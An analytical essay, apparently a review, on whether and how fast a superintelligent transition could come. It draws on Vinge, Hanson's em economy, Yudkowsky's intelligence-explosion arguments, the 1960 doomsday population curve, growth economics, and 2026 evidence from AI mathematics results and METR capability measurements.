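An observer can't work out the second belief from the first. Suppose he gives Deep Blue a 5 percent chance of sacrificing its queen. He would put its chance of winning at 20 percent after the sacrifice and 60 percent after the quiet move he expects. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, with the probabilities in the observer's own forecast. If RandomBlue sacrifices its queen, he has no reason to revise the 20 percent. If Deep Blue does it, he learns that Deep Blue compared the two moves and rated the sacrifice higher. Since Deep Blue judges positions better than he does,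 he should raise his estimate well above 20 percent, probably to more than 60. He can't get the second belief from the first because he can't calculate everything that follows from each move. If he could, his forecast of the moves would already include the result.

A forecaster who knows a greater mind's goal can predict outcomes. If he doesn't know the goal, he can sometimes infer it from what the mind has brought about so far, and expect more of the same. But he still can't predict how the mind will reach its goal, or what will happen to things the goal leaves out. Someone who knows that Deep Blue will win a chess game can't say which pieces will still be on the board at the end. People in a world of greater minds might be more like the pieces than the opponent, in which case a forecaster who knew the goal still couldn't predict what would happen to them.

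Even who wins a game depends on more than skill. An ordinary chess program that starts without its queen will lose to many players it would normally beat easily, while a program designed for that handicap does much better. Greater intelligence is also no help in a simple enough game, such as noughts and crosses, where any careful child can hold a superintelligence to a draw.

### The limit that fell in October 2026

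In 1998 Nielsen observed that computer scientists had resolved virtually none of the important questions about which problems are hard. He expected that we would learn from the answers what even a dominant AI could and could not do. A year later Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed an answer, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. A better method might need only 2 to the power of n/2, or n/10. The hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n. Hundreds of studies in computer science and biology relied on this hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with three leading researchers.

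On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that their models had both found the proofs on 16 October. Apart from a constant factor, the new exponent is n × log log n ÷ √(log n). This grows slightly more slowly than n, so it falls below any fixed fraction of n when n is large enough.

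Suppose a forecaster in 1999 had listed two limits on what any future mind could do, one based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the other on the theorem about Succinct Circuit Value. Only the limit based on the theorem would have lasted 27 years, because nobody had proved the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis publicly, told the interviewer that he felt vindicated.

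Belief in a limit can also discourage people from testing it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a different mathematical conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought belief in the conjecture had probably held people back. When a forecaster counts the experts who accept a limit, some of those experts may have stopped looking for a way past it.

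A slightly vaguer forecast would have held up, though. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no method can reduce the exponent to a smaller power of the problem's length, such as its 0.99th power. The new algorithms don't do this. Many of the old results still hold under the weaker hypothesis, with a tiny loss. One of them concerns finding a route that visits every point of a flat network once and returns to the start. Under the old hypothesis, the exponent had to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of points, which is the 0.5th power. Under the weaker one, it has to grow at least as fast as any power below 0.5, such as the 0.499th.

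The new methods are also useless in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm is sure to beat the best earlier ones. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, he reduced the figure from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, a number with 127 digits. A computer made of all the atoms in the observable universe could not store a problem that large. The refutations would not have proved the forecaster wrong if he had written only that 3-SAT would stay hard for every problem small enough to write down.

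The 1990 hypothesis is also unproved. Brunner and colleagues end by discussing even weaker assumptions that researchers could use instead if it fails.

AI has also confirmed a suspected limit. Mathematicians calculate the determinant and the permanent from a square table of numbers, using formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant can be found quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. An internal Claude model proved his conjecture in November, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Someone who relied on both conjectures at the start of 2026 would have been right about one of them.

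### Following the work of a stronger mind

Almost nobody foresaw the refutation, but experts could follow it once they had it, as Hanson would have expected. A team of three spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before the company published it. Fortnow noted that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement. Majdoddin finished his paper on 30 October. On 10 November, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the saving from 3-SAT to all nondeterministic Turing machines, idealised computers that can guess an answer and then check it.

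Majdoddin's paper describes how Claude models searched for the proofs, ran the calculations and drafted the text, while he chose the questions and decided which statements to make. So machines helped him understand what another machine had done. Hanson's argument allows for such help, but then people's understanding depends on machines they trust to explain things correctly.

The amount of work may also become a problem before its depth does. Three experts spent ten days each on one proof, or thirty working days in total. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated results. At the same rate, 300 of them would take 9,000 working days, or about 36 years for one person. Impagliazzo told the interviewer that AI would probably do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year". He would have preferred a human discoverer, who could have described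 the thinking behind the proof.

AI's mathematical work in 2026 is also a mild test of Vinge's claim. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model behind the May result had "executed like an amazing mathematician" but hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. That sounds like weak superhumanity, which Vinge always thought people could imagine.

Vinge's side also replies that these are single results, not a society. People posed the questions in their own terms, and each answer came with a proof that anyone with enough training and patience can check. A society of greater minds would choose its own questions, and most of what it did would not come with a proof. Even a society of minds like ours can be hard to explain, and historians still disagree about why Rome fell.

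## The view that there will be no sharp break

Several of the 1998 commentators expected the change to greater minds to come in stages. They accepted that machines would surpass people, but thought the world would speed up without reaching a point where the old rules no longer applied.

### More's surge

Max More made the fullest case for this view. He was sure that people would eventually build AI of human ability, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would follow quickly. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and scientists had not yet used it to make anyone smarter. A machine that thought faster would still need better ideas about what intelligence is.

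He doubted even more that a superintelligence could change everything in weeks, and wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. A mind that designed a medicine in an afternoon might need two years to learn whether patients who took it lived longer. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first.

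More's argument holds only while the machine depends on slow partners. He himself made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). In that world a superintelligence could do its own building, though it would still have to wait for the patients.

### Easy improvements come first

Hanson's objection concerned the machine's progress in improving itself. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer that works on making itself 1 percent smarter. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one is just as hard, the engineer gets faster each time. Each step then takes about 1 percent less time than the last, and infinitely many steps fit into 101 years. But if each improvement is 2 percent harder than the one before, each step takes about 1 percent longer, so the engineer keeps getting smarter, but ever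 more slowly.

Hanson thought the second case more typical, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip designers much more capable, yet chips kept improving at about the same rate because the designs also got harder. He added that a single gain in intelligence lowers the cost of some kinds of work once, so output jumps but need not grow faster afterwards.

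Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the dispute as a question about the size of k. In nuclear physics, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Yudkowsky used it for the return on intelligence that a mind invests in improving intelligence. If k is below 1, improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the economy speeds up gradually, a view he attributed to Hanson. If it is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. He expected an explosion because an AI could use its discoveries to make its own mind larger or faster, which people have never been able to do with their brains. Human progress through schools and chip factories may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI would do.

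His account of the first nuclear reactor also shows how much the slow part of a process can matter. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission fragments, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. More's human partners resemble the late neutrons in that they set the pace as long as the process can't sustain itself without them. If it ever can, the pace may increase very suddenly.

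### How a curve reaches infinity

Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes the same time. But suppose the first doubling takes 16 years and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + …, which approaches 32 years but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 32 years, so the quantity has no finite value at the end. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

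The general equation, as Sandberg gives it, is dX/dt = gX^φ. X is the quantity, perhaps knowledge or population, and g is a constant. The exponent φ decides what happens:

- If φ is less than 1, X keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls.
- If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and X grows exponentially.
- If φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as X rises, and X becomes infinite on a definite date.

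That date is 1 ÷ ((φ − 1) × r) years away, where r is the growth rate at the start. If r is 1/32, or about 3.1 percent a year, the date is 32 years away when φ = 2, as in the example, and 320 years away when φ = 1.1. Any exponent above 1 gives a blow-up, but a small error in the exponent can move the date by centuries.

Sandberg notes that some economists choose equations that don't blow up, since reaching infinite knowledge in a finite time is absurd. He thinks this rules out too many equations, because an equation can describe growth well for centuries and fail only near the end, where the infinity is a sign that some other process must take over.

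Gregory Benford had remarked in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" can turn any singularity into something finite. Suppose the quantity in the example starts at 1 and meets a drag that increases with the cube of its size, which would stop its growth at 1,000. The drag would reduce growth by 1 percent when the quantity reached 10 and by 10 percent when it reached 100. The early figures alone would therefore look almost exactly like a curve to infinity.

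### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known curve of this kind appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that because people can communicate and form coalitions, larger numbers help them overcome nature and grow faster still, whereas biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth.

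Their best fit was N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99, where N is the number of people and τ the number of years left until late 2026. The typical error was about 7 percent. The exponent φ is about 2.01, so a population twice as large grows about twice as fast, and each doubling uses up about half of the remaining time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own prediction a margin of five and a half years either way, but still named a specific day, Friday, 13 November 2026.

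Von Foerster and his colleagues meant their doomsday equation partly as a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would fill the universe and used the equation to get attention. The paper also traces the curve back to a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The constants give the following values, which can be set beside United Nations estimates.

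| Date | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2025 | 179 | 8.3 |

For thirty years the real population was ahead of the forecast. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ slightly on when population fell behind. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the shortfall from about 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still ahead in 1994. The curve gives 5.64 billion for the start of 1994, within about 1 percent of modern estimates, which are not much more precise than that themselves.

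The forecast had begun to fail well before then. The curve required a growth rate of 1.9 percent a year in 1975 and 3 percent in 1993. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent, and from about the mid-1970s it was below the rate the curve required. But the population was still above the curve at that point and took almost two decades to fall below it, so anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast sound for most of that time.

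The feedback loop broke because people had fewer children as they became richer. Larger populations still improved technology, but those improvements no longer led to more people. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended roughly halving the birth rate, and IBTimes UK puts today's rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level, although no world authority ordered the change.

Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) argues that falling birth rates cancelled a singularity that had been on its way, and that AI could put it back on course. If a company can buy machines that do research, growth no longer has to wait for people to have children and educate them. This is a good reason to doubt that falling birth rates rule out a singularity, but the machines would also have to keep making discoveries, which is the question Hanson raised.

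Alexander Chislenko, another 1998 commentator, drew a more general warning from such curves. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. People had plotted population growth until it slowed, then energy use, then space travel, and then computing power. He suspected that whatever is rising fastest attracts the most attention just before it peaks.

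### Economists look for the break

Hanson doubted Vinge's sudden break but thought that economic history contained large changes in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modelled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of steady growth. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and about every 6 years under industry. In each new period it grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If a fourth period followed this pattern, the economy would double every week or two.

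Two transitions are thin evidence for a third, and Hanson claimed only that they weakly suggested one. His account also doesn't fit fully in either camp. Growth is smooth within each period and no curve goes to infinity, but a person who went from an economy that doubles in years to one that doubles in days would probably call the change a singularity.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted one accelerating curve to world output over the last twelve thousand years, allowing for random shocks. In the median run of the model, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman, who did not believe in infinite output, took the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth makes it look, and that it could collapse if it used up its natural resources. Growth was faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and slower in recent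 decades. Output can become infinite by a given date only if the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, but since 1960 the world economy has become several times larger while its growth rate has fallen.

The economist William Nordhaus tested for signs of an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other things. Computing gets cheaper every year. If people buy so much more of it that its share of the economy rises, the whole economy will eventually grow nearly as fast as computing does. If its share falls, as food's share of household spending did when food became cheap, the slow-growing parts of the economy will limit overall growth. Most of his tests indicated that a singularity was not approaching. A few pointed towards one, including the rising share of income that goes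 to owners of capital, but the changes were so slow that he estimated it was about a century away.

His data predate systems that could do much of a programmer's job. More recent work is therefore about what happens as machines take over one task after another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks which are hard to improve can limit overall growth. Suppose a product needs a hundred equally long tasks, all done by people. If machines do 50 of them at no cost, the same workers can concentrate on the rest and make twice as much. With 90 automated they make ten times as much, and with 99 a hundred times. When machines take over the last task, labour no longer limits output.

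That arithmetic supports both sides. For most of the process, the economy stays fairly ordinary despite astonishing machines, because people remain the bottleneck. Near the end, automating each further task makes a far larger difference than automating the one before. Whether anyone would experience this as a break depends largely on whether automating the last ten tasks takes fifty years or two.

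In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They argued that because AI workers can be copied, higher output could again lead to more workers. They reviewed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody could yet be confident of it.

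### AI as normal technology

Vinge himself gave a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. As an exercise, he supposed that software never caught up with hardware, which he had ranked as the second most likely outcome in 1998. He sketched three futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", nuclear powers resume their arms race. "The Golden Age" is long and peaceful, with slow progress. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and the survivors rebuild it. Only the golden age closely resembles the smooth future that More hoped for, and Vinge recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as a safeguard against the other two.

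The most influential recent statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the long process in which people and institutions learn to use those products. Something different limits how fast each stage can go. Factories gained little from electric motors when owners just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the buildings around many small motors and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals or on roads. They expect the largest economic effects to be decades away.

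Their position has since become more conditional. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI research accelerating out of control within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, roughly a system that can replace people at nearly everything. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about when, and whether, it will come. The condition also makes the normal-technology view harder to refute, because the view now excludes any technology that would break the pattern.

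### Fast machines and a slow economy

By late 2026 the two kinds of evidence had diverged widely. METR puts the "time horizon" of the best public models, the length of task they complete half the time, at 27 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January, found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year.

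The economy shows no sharp break. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 percent in November. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, and Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. By comparison, American employers dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

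There are some signs of change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. But so far these figures look more like the slow spread of the electric motor in its early years than a sharp break.

People who expect a break reply that it would appear in output last. Firms have to buy machines and reorganise before they can produce more, so capabilities would change first, starting with the work of building AI. The population curve partly supports this reply, since its growth rate turned long before its total fell behind. But only someone tracking the growth rate would have seen the change early.

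The strongest evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR's researchers, who examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was very uncertain. They saw no major obstacle in the next twelve months, but they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the work. Zvi stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they found no strong diminishing returns. If they are right, this counts against Hanson's objection, at least for now.

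Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR rejects faster growth in computing power as the cause. A doubled rate also does not reveal the shape of the curve, since it would fit a path to infinity, a move to a faster exponential like Hanson's, or the steep middle of a curve that later flattens. The years used for comparison may have been unusually slow, too.

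Naam mainly objects that tidy tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own researchers, he calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from the tests predict the same success rate on tasks more than thirty times as long. Thirtyfold is only about five doublings, so a fixed gap of that size would mean a delay of about a year and a half at the current pace measured by METR. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, and if that continues, rapid gains on the tests will be a worse and worse guide to progress in research.

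The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. In the same article, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

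A deeper problem with any curve of machine ability is that intelligence has no natural unit, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues. Von Foerster could count people, and two billion people are twice as many as one billion. Test scores can usually rank models, but they can't show how many times better one is than another. Rescaling the scores can make the same models, in the same order, appear to improve steadily, exponentially or towards infinity. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because hours are real units, but a 20-hour task need not be twice as hard as a 10-hour one.

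A more direct measure is how much of the research process still needs people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring the training of a model, 35 percent for launching it, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needed one task of each of these three kinds and the failures were independent, agents would complete it without help about 7 percent of the time.

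## A world of uploaded minds

An upload would be a copy of a person's brain in a computer, accurate enough to behave and work as the person did. Uploads are the easiest inhabitants of such a world to reason about, because they start out as people. Vinge, in his exchange with Finney and colleagues, thought uploading had the particular advantage of avoiding most arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. In its simplest form, though, uploading gives only weak superhumanity. That makes it a disappointing route to superintelligence, but it lets forecasters start from what they know about human beings.

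### Moravec's patient

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea of uploading minds famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes an operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with sensors on his brain, measures the top layer of cells and writes a program that behaves like them. The patient can press a button to let the program take over from the cells for a moment and check that he feels no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and goes on to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. What people would do with uploaded minds is a separate question from whether the operation is possible and whether the patient would survive it.

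Moravec's patient finds a speed control and sets his mind to run a thousand times faster. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, which now feels to him like nearly seven minutes. Boredom might soon become unbearable, so he edits his own program to delay it, and then enlarges his memory. He stores backups in case of accidents, travels between planets as a laser signal, and makes copies of himself that go off separately and later pool their memories. He can also take on other people's memories. Moravec thought that, in the long run, people would mostly remember things that had happened to someone else, and our present ideas of identity and death would stop making sense.

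Moravec wanted this because he expected intelligent robots to arrive anyway, and did not want to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He wrote a few sentences about copying and did not ask who would pay for the copies or what they would live on. Robin Hanson took up both questions six years later.

### The wage at which copying stops

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that copying a brain would be easier than designing a mind. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of computer without understanding what the program does. Similarly, engineers who knew how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours could copy the whole brain without knowing how it thinks.

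His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would need no schooling and could start work at once. She is indifferent to having a double, so she agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy can begin in debt for its own computer, as long as its wages cover the repayments.

As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 human lawyers do such work for $100 an hour, and that each doubling of the number of lawyers halves the wage. Running a copy costs $2 an hour, day and night, for hardware, power and the loan, so a copy that works twelve hours a day must earn $4 per hour of work to cover this. This lawyer wants her copies to earn $5, so that they have something left for pleasure. She keeps agreeing to be copied until the wage falls to $5, at which point there are 2 million lawyers, nearly all of them her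 copies. If a second, equally good lawyer will accept $4.50, her copies take over the work and the number rises to about 2.2 million.

Copying therefore stops when the wage falls to the lowest that any capable upload will accept, and that wage can't stay below $4. Human lawyers, who need food and housing, would have left the profession long before then. Human populations now rarely grow until wages fall this far, because it takes about twenty years to raise a worker and economies have grown faster than populations. Uploads would multiply as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

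Hanson expected the same in other trades, though more slowly where uploads had to borrow money to train. Cleaners would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early uploads would lack good bodies. The survivors would be people who value life even when it is hard or short. He thought evolution would favour those who see the end of a copy as losing a few hours' experience, like forgetting a party after drinking too much.

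Hanson argued that almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. People who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He advised his readers to rely less on their earning power and more on shares and property. But many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson suggested taxing uploads and giving the money to those who lost out, but admitted that governments often fail to make such transfers.

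### The age of em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) developed the argument into a detailed description of a society of emulations, which he calls "ems". He estimates that scanning about a thousand people who compete for the same jobs would be enough to bring almost all wages to within about four times the cost of hardware and supporting services. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person and known by a single name, such as John.

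An em can run faster by paying more, and over a wide range the cost rises in proportion to speed. At a thousand times human speed, the lawyer's copy would cost $2,000 per clock hour but still $2 per hour she experiences. She would live a thousand years in one calendar year, and a human colleague's lunch hour would last her six weeks. Hanson expects the economy to double roughly every month, which means 4,096-fold growth in a year. But a month would feel like 83 years to her, so she would see the economy grow more slowly than ours does.

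Fast minds also have a reason to live close together, because distance delays their conversations. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's, that feels like a tenth of a second, which is short enough for normal conversation. If the same mind called New York from London, each reply would seem to take at least 37 seconds. Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few dense cities, where about half the volume is taken up by cooling pipes that carry ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out. The buildings would look harsh from outside, but the ems would spend their leisure and most of their working hours in virtual rooms as beautiful as they wanted.

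Ems would do most of their work through "spurs", copies they make at the start of a working day and end or retire at its close. Minds also grow inflexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete and would have to retire. A retiree can live more cheaply by running more slowly, until storing her memory costs more than running her mind. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile speed as a ten-billionth of the human rate. At that speed, a mind running since the Big Bang would have experienced about sixteen months.

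Biological humans would live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. The era might last only a year or two in calendar time, and Hanson says little about what comes next.

The early steps of this argument are much stronger than the later ones. If copies are cheap and nobody prevents them, low wages follow from ordinary supply and demand. But Hanson also expects ems to be married, religious and early risers, because productive people today tend to be. Rising early may help only people whose offices open at nine, and ems can choose when their simulated day begins.

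Hanson knows that errors accumulate. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson, in an interview, put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. A book with a hundred independent claims, each 93 percent likely to be true, would have odds of about 0.7 in a thousand of being entirely right, but it would still be right about most things.

### Digital people

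Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew on Hanson's book in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). He calls the book fascinating but often "overly specific", and doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with the one it describes. He cares less about wages than about what people could learn from copies and do to them.

He argues that natural science has advanced faster than the study of human behaviour, partly because nobody can run clean experiments on people. People who meditate, for example, differ in many other ways from people who don't. A digital person could make a copy that meditates for several years at high speed, compare it with herself, and then decide whether to meditate. She could also have copies hear the same argument from speakers of different races and see whether they reach different conclusions.

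She could learn little from one pair of copies, because the one that meditates might also happen to fall in love. She would need many pairs, and even then the answer might hold only for her. Each copy would also occupy hardware that a worker could pay to use. In Hanson's economy, where wages barely cover the rent, few people could afford to spend years finding out whether they like meditation. The science Karnofsky describes would require a richer society than Hanson's, or one that limits copying.

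Whoever controls a virtual environment controls almost everything that happens to the people in it. A considerate designer could abolish hunger and disease, and could make assault impossible by never transmitting the signals for a punch. If the law let server owners run whatever they liked, they could copy people, experiment on them and force them to work. Karnofsky therefore thinks a tolerable digital world would need enforceable human rights from the start.

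Mistakes in a digital society might be permanent. Digital people need not age or die, and a ruler could program their world to return to an earlier state whenever someone threatened to replace him or a new religion became dominant. The same method could protect a constitution. Outsiders could still destroy or hack the server, but it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. A society that keeps undoing its own changes would also soon fall behind rivals that don't, so this kind of lock-in is most plausible for a very remote colony or a government without competitors.

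### Copies that give themselves up

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that the competition Hanson described would produce groups of related copies whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

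Competition over wages creates the pressure to form such groups. An ordinary copy of the lawyer costs $4 per working hour because she has to pay for the hours when she rests. Her employer could instead save her state on a morning when she is fresh, wake a copy for one hour's work, and delete it. That hour costs $2, and if the copy drafts twice as much in it as in an average hour, each page costs a quarter as much. When wages are close to the floor, an advantage of that size would drive anyone who refused deletion out of the market.

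A group could also teach a skill to thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupil and delete the rest. It could test a copy's loyalty exhaustively and keep replacing it with the same saved state, so that its values never drifted. Shulman points out that some people already hold views that would let them accept being deleted or replaced in this way. Soldiers die for their countries, and in a 2009 survey more than a third of philosophers leaned towards thinking that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

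The most alarming case is war. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of its own inhabitants. People who care about their own lives would find this appalling, but the loss would be routine for a superorganism, which deletes members every day and can soon replace them. More hopefully, Shulman suggested that two hostile states could place joint teams of trusted copies everywhere to check that neither was building forbidden weapons, and could reset the inspectors regularly so that they carried no secrets home.

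Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts and property rights would secure most of these gains at much lower cost. A copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, and a group that kept resetting everyone to one state would lose this improvement. He added that loyalty in nature and in business is strong in small units and weak in large ones. He thought em organisations would be at most somewhat larger than ours.

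His reply works well for offices, where the spurs in his own account already provide much of the saving Shulman described. It works less well for war, because contracts depend on a reliable enforcer, and hostile states may not have one.

### Whom would the employers copy?

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, attacked the book in a review for Econlib (2016). Hanson constantly infers what ems will do from what humans do, but he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If they did, most of Hanson's details about love, status and politics would be wrong. Caplan also thought that employers would use pain and the threat of death, since Stalin's nuclear scientists built the bomb under fear of execution.

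Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have varied a lot in these respects without becoming alien. Between 1820 and 1850, men in America, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. Ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and torturing such people does not get them to think harder.

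*Caplan Debate Status* recounts that Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Using Caplan's list of complaints, Hanson put the figure at 63 percent and said that half of those errors followed from Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like.

Caplan expected ems to begin as slaves because most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard them as human. Hanson pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. But whoever later holds the file need not meet those expectations. Hanson had written in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up as millions of slaves. He had also predicted that investors would look for people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Caplan's objection largely extends that prediction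 further than Hanson wanted to.

### Bans, bottlenecks and rebellion

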